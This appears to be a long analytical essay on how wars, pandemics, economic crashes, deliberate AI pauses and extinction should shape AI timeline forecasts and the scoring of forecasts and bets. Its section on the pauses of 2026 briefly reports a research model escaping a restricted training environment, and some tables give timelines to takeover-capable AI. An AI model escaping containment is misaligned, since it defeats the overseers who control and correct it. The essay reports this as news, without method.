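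AI's test scores may overstate how much it helps in a real laboratory. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted the laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those who could use both language models and the internet, 5.2% completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who could use only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. Forecasters had expected 27% of the group with language models to succeed. After seeing the results, they lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

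The trial used models from the summer of 2025, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. The forecasters said they would raise their estimate of the risk to 0.7% if a later trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. Their threshold for an outbreak was also only 100,000 deaths, and outbreaks of that size are much too small to delay AI on their own. COVID-19 killed at least 70 times as many people.

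Even a small outbreak could delay AI if the public blamed AI for it. Karlin imagines an AI-assisted pandemic, many times worse than COVID-19, that creates a worldwide taboo against AI, and he suspects it would make little difference whether AI was responsible. Laws and public opinion would cause the delay, which could last long after laboratories reopened. Without such a reaction, a repeat of COVID-19 would probably delay AI by months at most. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity could delay it by many years, but nobody has carefully estimated how long.

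### Economic collapse

A depression as bad as that of the 1930s is unlikely in any given year. At the 2023 estimate's rate of 0.5% a year, the chance of one is 2% by the end of 2030 and 7% by the end of 2040. A severe stock-market crash is much more common. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen by nearly half or more three times since 1970, in 1973–74, 2000–02 and 2007–09. If that rate continues, the chance of another such fall is about 19% by the end of 2030 and 53% by the end of 2040.

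A crash would first reduce funding for AI, and soon after the supply of chips and the number of staff. Companies such as Google and Meta can pay for much of their computing from advertising profits, but OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on investors and would have to slow their expansion if those investors withdrew. The chip supply could shrink because TSMC might postpone some of its American plants if its customers cancelled orders.

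Demand for AI chips was still strong in 2026. TSMC's sales reached $40.2 billion in the second quarter, up 12.1% from the previous quarter, and orders for AI servers helped fill its most advanced production lines, according to Focus Taiwan. This growth is weaker evidence against a crash than it looks, because part of TSMC's revenue is investors' money that AI companies have spent on chips. It would be more reassuring if AI companies could pay for their chips with revenue from their own customers.

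Past crashes hurt technology companies badly but did not set computing back for long. The Nasdaq, an index weighted towards technology, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. World chip sales dropped by about a third in 2001 but had passed their earlier peak by 2004. They fell by about 9% in 2009, then reached a new record the next year. The telephone companies that went bankrupt after 2000 left behind fibre-optic cable that others used for decades.

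AI chips left over from a crash would become outdated sooner. The world's AI computing power is growing 3.3-fold a year, so the total from three years ago is less than 3% of today's. A buyer who bought data centres cheaply after a crash could keep running existing models and continue research, but would soon need new chips to train much larger ones. Two or three years of lost growth is a reasonable guess for a crash like the dot-com crash, based on how long the chip industry took to recover.

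A crash could also help AI. Engineers would be cheaper to hire, and companies under pressure to cut costs might replace workers with AI sooner. Large, profitable companies would benefit most, because they could keep buying chips while their rivals failed.

### What slower computing growth costs

Whitfill and his co-authors worked out how slower growth in computing power would affect AI's abilities, which they measured by METR's time horizon. An AI with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

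In their model, the time horizon depends on the computing power used for training, C, multiplied by a factor A for the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need computing power, E. The rate of improvement is

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ how much additional experiments help. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Computing power therefore drives both training and algorithms, and if its growth halves, the growth of the time horizon halves as well.

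Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share their algorithms but differ in training computation. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of computation, and one slope fitted both families well. The gains levelled off slightly for the largest models, so the researchers do not regard the test as decisive.

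They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which the growth of its computing power slows from about 2028. AI that succeeds half the time at month-long tasks arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the old trend predicts. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If the levelling-off among the largest models is real, the delays are longer still, and AI that can do week-long tasks arrives seven years late instead of two. These dates are already out of date, because AI progressed faster in 2026 than the old trend predicted, but harder milestones would still be delayed longer than easier ones.

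Those results describe a lasting slowdown, whereas a war or crash might freeze computing power for two years before growth resumes. The model implies that distant milestones would then arrive two years late. Nearer milestones would be delayed less, because researchers could keep improving algorithms with the chips they had. If β is 1, which means that doubling A halves the rate of further improvement, AI would make about half a year's normal progress during the freeze and end it roughly 18 months behind.

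### Shocks to AI that does its own research

Karlin's five-year guess assumes that the war comes before AI is substantially speeding up AI research. After that point, he argues, AI would supply its own researchers, and the loss of human experts and investors would matter less. By November 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was already speeding up progress at one leading company by a factor of 1.7.

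Automating AI research protects AI progress from some shocks more than others. It helps most in a pandemic, since software can replace researchers who are ill or dead, although it can't yet operate a chip factory. It helps less in an economic crash, because running thousands of automated researchers costs money. It helps least in a war over Taiwan, because automated researchers run on the same scarce chips as the experiments they design.

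Whitfill and colleagues leave this effect out of their main model by assuming that computing power alone limits progress. They also sketch a version in which research labour counts. With their figures for OpenAI, 10% more labour eventually makes algorithms about 6% better. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and algorithms that are 6% better are worth 6% more researchers. The next improvement is then about 4%, the one after that is 2.5%, and the total gain levels off at about 18%. Progress could sustain itself without new chips only if each 10% increase in labour improved algorithms by at least 10%. AI could still pass that threshold, because the figures come from limited data on one company and better algorithms might make each AI researcher cleverer as well as letting more of them run on the same chips.

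The order of events may matter more than the exact threshold. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, while US officials think the danger of an invasion of Taiwan will rise in 2028 at the earliest. If both are right, a war would come too late to delay that researcher. It could still delay transformative AI, because spreading AI through the economy may take far more chips than using it for research.

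## Government halts and deliberate slowdowns

Rapid progress toward transformative AI may make a government halt more likely, since people can decide to stop AI development because it is advancing quickly. The chance of a pandemic starting doesn't depend on AI progress in this way.

The slowdowns of 2026 mostly followed that pattern. According to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra in early August because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. A month later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). One of his two reasons was that AI had been "advancing drastically fast" since roughly the summer.

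A constant yearly hazard is therefore a poor model of a halt. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page for *AI 2027* says major government intervention is unlikely before someone builds an automated research engineer, and predicts that governments "will consider extreme moves" soon afterwards. A forecaster who agrees might put the chance of a halt at 2% a year before that point and 15% a year after it. With those numbers, halts would have little effect on a forecast for AI that automates coding, but a large effect on a forecast for superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans in every field).

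### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Some of the people who could order a halt read AI forecasts. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, and Kokotajlo has testified to a Senate subcommittee. When Lifland and colleagues predicted a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, they said it was "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow development. If the forecast persuaded governments to do so, the milestone might not arrive in 2027.

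An invented example shows the difficulty this creates for an unconditional forecast. Suppose transformative AI has an 80% chance of arriving by some deadline if nobody halts it, and no chance if somebody does. A legislature follows one forecaster, and the chance that it orders a halt is three-quarters of the probability she publishes. If she publishes 80%, the chance of a halt is 60%, and the true probability that transformative AI arrives by the deadline falls to 32%. If she corrects her forecast to 32%, the chance of a halt drops to 24%, and the true probability rises to 61%.

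One number survives its own publication. Calling the published probability p, she needs

p = 0.8 × (1 − 0.75p)

which gives p = 50%. The chance of a halt is then 37.5%, and 80% of the remaining 62.5% is 50%.

Such a number doesn't always exist. Suppose the legislature orders a halt if, and only if, the forecast is above 50%. Any forecast above 50% then makes the true probability zero, and any other forecast makes it 80%, so no unconditional forecast can be correct. The forecaster can still publish 80% as the probability if nobody orders a halt, which is correct whatever the legislature does.

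Forecasts can also be partly self-fulfilling. A government that expects superintelligence by 2030 may join the race to build it, and diplomats who expect a treaty to fail may not try to negotiate one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Whether a pause is feasible depends partly on what the heads of leading AI companies will support.

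Nobody has measured how strongly AI forecasts affect policy. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed security incidents, which probably influenced the company more than any published forecast did. A single forecaster likely has a small effect, but a forecast that many experts share could have a larger one.

### Removing halts and conditioning on no halt

"The chance of AI if there is no halt" can mean two things. A forecaster can remove halts, by supposing they are impossible and estimating how often AI would arrive. Or she can condition on no halt, by estimating how often AI arrives in only those futures where no halt happens. The same distinction matters in medicine. Patients who never have an operation are mostly those who were not very ill, so their survival rate doesn't show what would happen if surgeons stopped operating.

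Suppose fast and slow worlds are equally likely. Without a halt, AI arrives by the deadline in 80% of fast worlds and 20% of slow ones. Halts happen in 50% of fast worlds, because rapid progress frightens people, and in 10% of slow worlds. Out of 100 worlds:

| | Fast | Slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All worlds | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Worlds with a halt | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Worlds without a halt | 25 | 45 | 70 |
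| AI arrives, and there is no halt | 20 | 9 | 29 |
| AI would arrive if halts were impossible | 40 | 10 | 50 |

If halts are removed from every world, the probability of AI by the deadline is 50%. Among only the worlds where no halt happens, it is 29 out of 70, or 41%. The second figure is lower because halts happen mostly in fast worlds, so only 36% of the worlds without a halt are fast. If a halt always prevents AI by the deadline, the unconditional probability is 29%. Multiplying the 50% by the 70% chance of no halt would give 35%, which is too high because it treats halts as equally likely in all worlds.

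A legislator deciding whether to order a halt needs the 50% figure. The 41% figure would understate the probability if she does nothing, because it comes mainly from worlds where progress never alarmed anyone. But if scorers cancel forecasts when a halt occurs, a forecaster who correctly says 50% on many such questions would see only 41% of the remaining ones come true and would look too confident about fast progress. Scorers can reduce this bias by comparing forecasts only among worlds with a similar pace of progress. In the example, the two figures are the same within each group, at 80% in fast worlds and 20% in slow ones.

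Longer timelines could instead make a pause more likely, as the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. If the example's halt rates were 10% in fast worlds and 50% in slow ones, conditioning on no halt would give 59% instead of 41%, while removing halts would still give 50%.

Both views can be right, because slow worlds have more years in which a halt could happen. Suppose the yearly chance of a halt is 15% in a fast world, where AI would take three years, and 5% in a slow world, where it would take fifteen. Within the first three years, halts happen in 39% of fast worlds and 14% of slow ones. Over the full fifteen years, they happen in 54% of slow worlds. Halts therefore happen mostly in fast worlds if the deadline is near, but may happen mostly in slow ones if it is distant.

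Alexander's estimate of the danger from AI raises the same issue. He puts the chance of disaster at 20% and the chance of a well-designed pause between the United States and China at 40%. He rejects lowering the 20% to 12% to account for the pause, because he expects pauses mostly in worlds that would have gone better anyway, and because a pause may only postpone the danger. The 12% figure would be right if a pause were equally likely in every world and always prevented disaster.

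### Whether forecasts should count halts

The main argument for leaving halts out of a forecast is that it then shows decision-makers what happens if they do nothing. People also explain proposals for a halt by describing what would happen without one. According to *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's announcement of its July 2026 policy scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 with "decisive action" by the American and Chinese governments, and would have arrived in 2030 without it. An unconditional date of, say, 2033 would match neither future.

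Guessing at politics also adds error to a forecast, and readers can't easily separate that error from the forecaster's view of the technology. The AI Futures Project has left slowdowns out of its forecasts since August.

However, people who must plan for the actual world need forecasts that account for halts. Mowshowitz says a plan is bad if it assumes that superintelligence can't arrive in 2027, or if it assumes that superintelligence will arrive then and has no fallback. He adds that collective action to slow AI would push his forecast dates later, but he doesn't estimate by how much.

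Readers also tend to overlook the condition on a forecast. Alexander gives a 50% chance by 2034 of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He says only in a footnote that his dates assume no nuclear war and no international pause, although he gives a pause a 40% chance in the same post. His unconditional date may not be much later, because the 40% covers the whole period until humans could no longer stop a hostile AI, and he expects that period to end about ten years after AI can do those jobs. But the post alone isn't enough to work out how much of the 40% falls before 2034.

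The assumption of no deliberate slowdown is also becoming less realistic. It described the world fairly well in 2024, but by December 2026 OpenAI had paused training twice and Anthropic was deliberately delaying its next model. Nobody will therefore observe a world in which development went as fast as technology allowed.

A forecaster can serve both groups by publishing two figures, one that leaves out halts and one that counts them. In the example of 100 worlds, these are 50% and 29%. The 21-point gap is her estimate of how much politics will matter, and readers who disagree about politics can change it while keeping her view of the technology. Her political forecast may be poor, but it is probably better than most of her readers could make themselves.

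### The pauses and proposals of 2026

OpenAI's slowdowns were short. During the August pause it moved resources to safety work, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). It had launched Astra by September 11, so concern about hacking delayed the model by about five weeks at most. On September 20 a research model escaped from a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The pause that followed lasted 11 days.

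OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) thought the companies might struggle to agree. In the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

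In November Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The aim is to slow a feedback loop in which each AI helps build a better one, without stopping AI development. Amodei opposes a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first and thinks companies can build it safely.

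Anthropic's own commitments are smaller. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on AI capabilities, and it will delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he likened the new commitment to slowing down to 85 km/h. He assumed that six more generations of models might be enough to reach the dangerous stage. Even if every wait delayed the next generation by the full 14 days, the total delay would be 12 weeks.

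Advisers to the US administration have opposed a legal speed limit. The Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. But Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators. The administration can accept inspection more easily than delay because inspection doesn't require a company to give up its lead.

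Talks between the United States and China have also done more to improve communication than to restrain AI development. Fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for the September meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The White House then announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which might help contain an accident but doesn't slow development. After another meeting in November, Trump said the two leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

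A stronger agreement may be possible without trust. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint is rational for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Inspections could provide that confidence, but each government would have to let its rival examine some of its most valuable infrastructure.

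### How far a pause at one company moves the date

A pause at one company can delay the first arrival of transformative AI by no more than that company's lead over its nearest rival. If the leader would build it in June 2027 and the next company in August, a six-month pause by the leader delays its arrival by two months. The same pause by a company in third place may not delay it at all. A voluntary pause can do more if it persuades rivals to join, which is why Altman's discussion of coordination matters more than the length of OpenAI's own pauses.

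The effect of a halt also depends on which work stops. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a six-week delay to pretraining would delay dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days if other research continues, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The 14-day wait does more because it affects every new model. If adopted throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

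### How far a national rule moves the date

By the same estimates, a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. They assume that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model of AI progress and estimated that superintelligence would arrive about four months later. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two.

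The delays are short because researchers can keep using the last model that completed its wait. If better AI doubled the speed of research every year, research using a 60-day-old model would be about 89% as fast as research using the newest one. If the speed doubled every three months, it would be about 63% as fast. A fixed wait slows research more as progress accelerates, which helps explain why it delays later milestones for longer.

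A longer wait could have a much larger effect. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a minimum wait before internal deployment that starts at 10 days and might rise to 90. The developer would file a digital fingerprint of each version with an auditor and could use that version only for safety tests until the wait ended. The post also cites an AI Futures Project idea to allow only AIs at least nine months old to help with AI research. If research speed doubled every three months, a nine-month-old model would support only an eighth of the speed that the newest one could.

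Foreign competition limits a national rule just as rivals limit one company's pause. Lifland thinks making AI very safe requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. But Kokotajlo argued in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. If so, a US rule would also slow China, and the world could gain more time than the length of the current lead.

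### How far an international halt moves the date

In the *AI 2040* scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to declare their large chip purchases and admit each other's inspectors. They pause all new training runs while they check that neither side is hiding more than about 1% of its AI computing power. Research resumes in 2030 at a controlled pace, stops again in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and continues towards superintelligence in 2040.

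That plan delays superintelligence by ten years, but it delays transformative AI by much less. In the scenario, as Hamamoto explains in *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), the US economy grows by about 50% in 2032. The usual rate is about 3%, so this growth would surely meet the definition of transformative AI. A forecaster who added ten years to every milestone to allow for this kind of slowdown would make a large mistake.

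Stricter agreements could delay all of these milestones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current AI. The agreement would limit the computation used in each training run and track AI chips to detect violations. Alexander thinks that a good pause could gain 20 to 50 years, though he prefers a controlled slowdown to a complete stop. He argues that better technology would eventually let small groups outside American and Chinese control race ahead.

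How long limits on chips would work depends on how much AI can improve without more chips. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought that restricting computing power alone might gain 15 to 30 years. Another objected that researchers would probably find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, unless the agreement also restricted what they could publish. A third replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power. If that is right, limits on chips would slow that progress too, but the remaining 10% could still undermine an agreement that lasted for decades.

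An agreement that collapses delays AI by less time than it lasted. Kokotajlo warns that companies might resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when they stopped. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, computing power would grow tenfold in about two years and a hundredfold in about four. If an agreement lasted four years, and the remaining research took three months afterwards instead of the year it would have taken without the agreement, the net delay would be three years and three months. *AI 2040* addresses this build-up of computing power by having the parties destroy data centres built under the agreement if it breaks down.

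Long halts also leave more time for other disasters. Alexander guesses that during a 30-year pause humanity would have a 5% chance of destroying itself with biological weapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through social decline. He calls these "fake numbers", but a forecaster who expects a decades-long halt should still include some risk of this kind before assuming that AI research will resume.

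### How likely each kind is

Short pauses at single companies are already common. On October 10, traders on the betting site Polymarket gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause training by the end of that month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). Such a pause would probably delay transformative AI worldwide by only days.

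Five of the authors of *AI 2040* have estimated the chances of longer slowdowns. Hamamoto reports their ranges, along with Lifland's median estimates of the time from an automated coder to AI capable of taking over the world:

| Course of events | Chance that it happens | Time to takeover-capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| Race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | About 1 year |
| Leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | About 1.1 years |
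| US regulation, without sabotage of China | 8–25% | About 1.5 years |
| US sabotage of Chinese AI to gain time | 8–15% | About 2 years by cyberattack, 3 with physical attacks |
| Verified international slowdown | 3–15% | About 6 years |

By these estimates, one company's restraint adds about five weeks to the race, national regulation adds six months and an international agreement adds five years. The five-year figure is shorter than the ten-year delay in *AI 2040* partly because it is a median across many ways of carrying out the plan, including worse ones. The sabotage option could also start a war, so forecasters should not treat it as independent of the chance of a conflict over Taiwan.

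In his interview, Kokotajlo gives a slightly higher range of 5–20% for the international plan "or something like it". Alexander's 40% is much higher, but his dates for AI are later, and he counts any well-designed pause before humans lose the ability to stop a hostile AI. If the United States decided to seek such a pause immediately, he would give the negotiations a 15% chance of success. The 40% therefore depends on future disasters, growing public alarm or a new US government. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave regulation a 30% chance of derailing their much harder milestone, but they counted every kind of rule.

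All of these estimates are judgements, and those in *AI 2040* were made before its authors moved their dates for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. Faster progress leaves less time to negotiate, but it may frighten governments into trying. A 3–15% chance of an international agreement before 2030 still seems reasonable, with the upper end more plausible if AI causes a serious accident.

A long halt can affect a forecast more than a short one, even if it is less likely. Suppose a forecaster thinks that, without any slowdown, AI has a 65% chance of arriving by mid-2030 and a 70% chance by the end of that year. She then allows a 20% chance of a national rule that delays AI by six months and a 10% chance of an international halt that lasts beyond 2030. If these slowdowns are unrelated to the pace of AI, her forecast for the end of 2030 falls to 0.7 × 70% + 0.2 × 65%, or 62%. The international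 halt accounts for seven of the eight points lost. It would lower the forecast by nine points instead of seven if it happened mainly when AI was progressing quickly and would otherwise have had a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2030.

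## Conditioning on humanity's survival, in forecasts and in bets

Unlike the other events that could stop AI, extinction would leave nobody to check the forecast. Forecasters sometimes allow for this by giving a date for transformative AI "conditional on survival". The phrase can mean that humanity survives until AI arrives, that people are still alive on some fixed date, or that they survive AI itself. Depending on the meaning, the condition can raise the chance of early AI, lower it or leave it unchanged.

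### What each condition does to a forecast

The earlier example used constant hazards of 0.10 a year for transformative AI and 0.02 a year for a permanent stop. If the stop is extinction from a cause other than AI, then by year 10 AI has come first in 58.2% of futures and extinction in 11.6%. The net probability of AI by year 10, which assumes extinction is impossible, is 63.2%.

A forecaster who assumes that no extinction comes before AI discards the 11.6% of futures in which it does. AI arrives by year 10 in 58.2 of the remaining 88.4 percentage points, or 65.9%. This is higher than 63.2% because in most of the discarded futures AI would have arrived after year 10. If a war would kill everyone in year 6, the forecaster keeps the future if AI arrives in year 4 but discards it if AI would have arrived in year 8. Out of 1,000 futures, extinction comes first in about 116, and without it AI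 would have arrived by year 10 in only about 50 of those, or 43%.

Even the condition "humanity survives until AI arrives" needs a time limit. Taken literally, it also excludes futures in which extinction comes first in year 30. Among the futures in which AI eventually arrives before extinction, it has arrived by year 10 in 69.9%.

Conditional on people being alive at year 10, the probability depends on how AI affects the risk of extinction. It is 63.2% if AI makes no difference to that risk, because survival is then no evidence about AI, and 65.9% if AI ends all other dangers when it arrives.

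AI itself could also cause extinction. Suppose there are no other threats, but AI has a 20% chance of killing everyone when it arrives. Out of 1,000 futures, AI arrives by year 10 in 632, and people survive it in 506 of those. In the other 368, AI has not arrived and everyone is alive. AI has arrived in 506 of the 874 futures with survivors, or 57.9%. This is lower than the 63.2% for all futures because being alive at year 10 is some evidence that AI has not arrived yet.

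The last possible condition is that humanity survives AI, whenever it comes. If early and late AI are equally dangerous, this condition removes the same share of futures with early AI as with late AI, so the forecast stays at 63.2%. If AI kills everyone in 30% of cases where it arrives in the first five years and 10% of cases where it arrives later, the forecast falls to 59.7%.

| What the forecaster assumes | Chance of AI by year 10 |
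|---|---|
| Extinction from other causes can come first | 58.2% |
| Extinction is impossible | 63.2% |
| No extinction before AI, within ten years | 65.9% |
| AI comes before extinction, at any date | 69.9% |
| People are alive at year 10, and the only danger is AI that kills everyone in 20% of cases | 57.9% |
| People survive AI, whenever it comes, and early AI is more dangerous | 59.7% |

Extinction from other causes has little effect at realistic rates. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put extinction from everything except engineered pathogens at 0.9% by 2100, or about 0.01% a year. At that rate, the ten-year figure rises by about a hundredth of a percentage point if we assume humanity doesn't go extinct before AI arrives.

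The danger from AI matters much more, because people disagree about it so widely. In October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, a post announcing a set of questions on the site, put the chance of doom at around 60%. Suppose each number were the chance that AGI causes extinction as soon as it arrives. Two forecasters who agreed on a 63.2% chance of AGI by year 10 would then report 63.0% and 40.7% if they counted only futures in which humans survive to that year. A reader would think they disagreed about the pace of AI progress.

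Forecasters should therefore state the assumption that nothing else destroys humanity before AI arrives, and separately give the probability that AI itself destroys humanity. Ideally, they would assume that extinction from other causes can't happen before AI arrives, rather than consider only the futures in which it doesn't, though the difference is tiny unless the risk is large. For some private decisions, it makes sense to consider only the futures in which people are alive on a fixed date. Someone choosing how much to save for 2045 will use the money only if she is alive then, so she should plan for futures in which people are alive that year.

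### Scores and bets that only survivors collect

A score that only survivors can receive rewards the forecaster for reporting the probability among survivors. Suppose a forecaster believes the 20% example. In the futures where anyone can grade her, AI has arrived by year 10 in 57.9%. If she reports a probability q, her average Brier score in those futures is

0.579 × (1 − q)² + 0.421 × q²

which is lowest, and therefore best, at q = 57.9%. Reporting her real belief of 63.2% costs her little, since the average score is 0.247 instead of 0.244. The incentive is much stronger if the question is whether humanity will be extinct. Her best answer is then 0%, however likely she thinks extinction is.

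Bets have the same problem. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a die lands on 4, 5 or 6, and nothing if it lands on 2 or 3. If it lands on 1, the world ends, and the bet is treated as cancelled with the buyer's money returned. A buyer who pays p dollars gets back 0.5 + p/6 dollars on average, so she breaks even when p = 0.5 + p/6, which gives a price of 60 cents. That is higher than the contract's 50% chance of paying would suggest, because the contract pays on three of the five rolls that leave anyone alive.

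In general, the price is the probability of the event multiplied by

(1 − chance of extinction if the event happens) / (1 − overall chance of extinction).

A market full of traders who understood this would overstate the chance of anything that makes extinction less likely.

The refund is the weakest assumption, since nobody returns stakes after the end of the world. The missing refund makes no difference to a buyer who would otherwise have kept the 60 cents until after the roll, because money would be worthless after a 1. But a buyer who would otherwise have spent it on lunch before the roll gives up that lunch, so the contract is worth only 50 cents to her. She could borrow the stake and repay it after the roll, but a lender who charged for the one-in-six chance of never being repaid would want 60 cents back for every 50 lent, so the contract would still be worth 50 cents.

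Another assumption of the model is that extinction comes before the payout. If a market asks whether a company will release a certain AI model by December, and that AI model would take two years to kill anyone, the winners can collect and spend their money first. Only the danger before settlement can distort the price, and that danger is small for most markets, which settle within a year or so.

Even over several years, the distortion is usually small. Suppose an invasion of Taiwan before 2030 has a 22% chance, and would cut the chance of extinction before 2030 from 5% to 1% by delaying AI. A $1 contract on the invasion would then be worth 22.7 cents instead of 22. A trader would also have to be sure whether the invasion raises or lowers the risk of extinction, and a war that might turn nuclear could raise it.

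The distortion is total in a market on extinction, where a winning "yes" bet can't pay anyone. One commenter on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, concluded that prediction markets would systematically underestimate existential threats, and added that a market also can't measure the chance of its own bankruptcy or of a law that forbids it to pay. Someone replied that people could bet on near misses, which leave them alive to collect. That could work for asteroids, since astronomers can count the ones that pass close to Earth. For AI or nuclear war, someone would still have to estimate how often a near miss becomes a catastrophe, which no market can settle.

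### The fine print on Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions about subjects such as poverty, inequality and economic growth. Unless otherwise stated, each is conditional on AGI not causing human extinction. The condition excludes extinction caused by AI but not by nuclear war. By October 2026 the median forecast for the number of biological humans five years after AGI was 8.79 billion. Someone who gives AGI a 60% chance of causing extinction could agree with that figure, although her unconditional median would be zero.

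One question in the series, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), can't follow the general rule. If forecasters had to assume that AGI does not cause extinction, the question would count only extinction from other causes.

The median forecast on Metaculus for when the first general AI will be devised, tested and "publicly announced" is November 2030. An AI that killed everyone before it was announced would not count, so the question includes a small condition that humanity survives until the announcement. This condition matters only to people who expect an AI catastrophe to be very sudden.

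Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* borrows its definition of a human from Metaculus, which counts any biological creature descended from people alive around 2000 through an unbroken chain of live births, or able to have children with such people. The market resolves "no" if "the entities operating Metaculus" know of even one living human anywhere in the observable universe. The definition leaves "yes" bettors one way to collect, which is for everyone to move into a computer, so that no biological humans remain, while Manifold keeps running. In the comments, a user defending the market's terms admitted he could not promise that anyone would manage to pay out after an ordinary extinction.

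Metaculus (2022) also asks when the last human will die if AI causes extinction before 2300, and the median answer is February 2046. The answers can never be scored, because the question is void without such an extinction and nobody would be left to grade them after one. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) uses a threshold that could leave a few thousand people alive to settle the question, although doing so would probably not be a priority for them.

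These problems don't prove that the published probabilities are too low. A comment quoted in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* half-jokingly called the lowest possible number the "optimal strategy" for the question about extinction by 2100. Another commenter replied that hardly anyone would gain from this, putting the chance that in 2100 the forecaster is alive, Metaculus still exists and the forecaster still cares about the points at around one in 10,000. Even a slight wish to be accurate would outweigh such a small incentive. The temptation to forecast too low is greater on questions that close within a decade, such as the one on extinction five years after AGI, which closes in 2036.

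Comparing forecasts with each other gives mixed evidence of bias. A commenter on the Manifold market multiplied five Metaculus forecasts, including the chance of superintelligence soon after weak AGI and the chance that a 95% fall in population ends in extinction. He got a 3.6% chance of extinction by AI before 2030, which was higher than Metaculus's forecast at the time of 1.4% for extinction from any cause by 2100. He thought the true figure was higher than 3.6% because the forecast events are correlated. But one of the five forecasts was for a "negative transition" to superintelligence, which includes outcomes much milder than mass death.

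A shorter chain of forecasts roughly matches the direct forecast of extinction. In September 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave AI a 3.39% chance of killing about 95% of humanity by 2100. Two years later, they gave humanity a 22% chance of dying out within 20 years if its population fell below 400 million, about 5% of today's. Multiplying these gives about 0.75%, close to the 1% on *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017). The check is weak because a disaster that killed 95% of people would probably end Metaculus too, so both estimates could be too low for the same reason.

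### Paying the pessimist first

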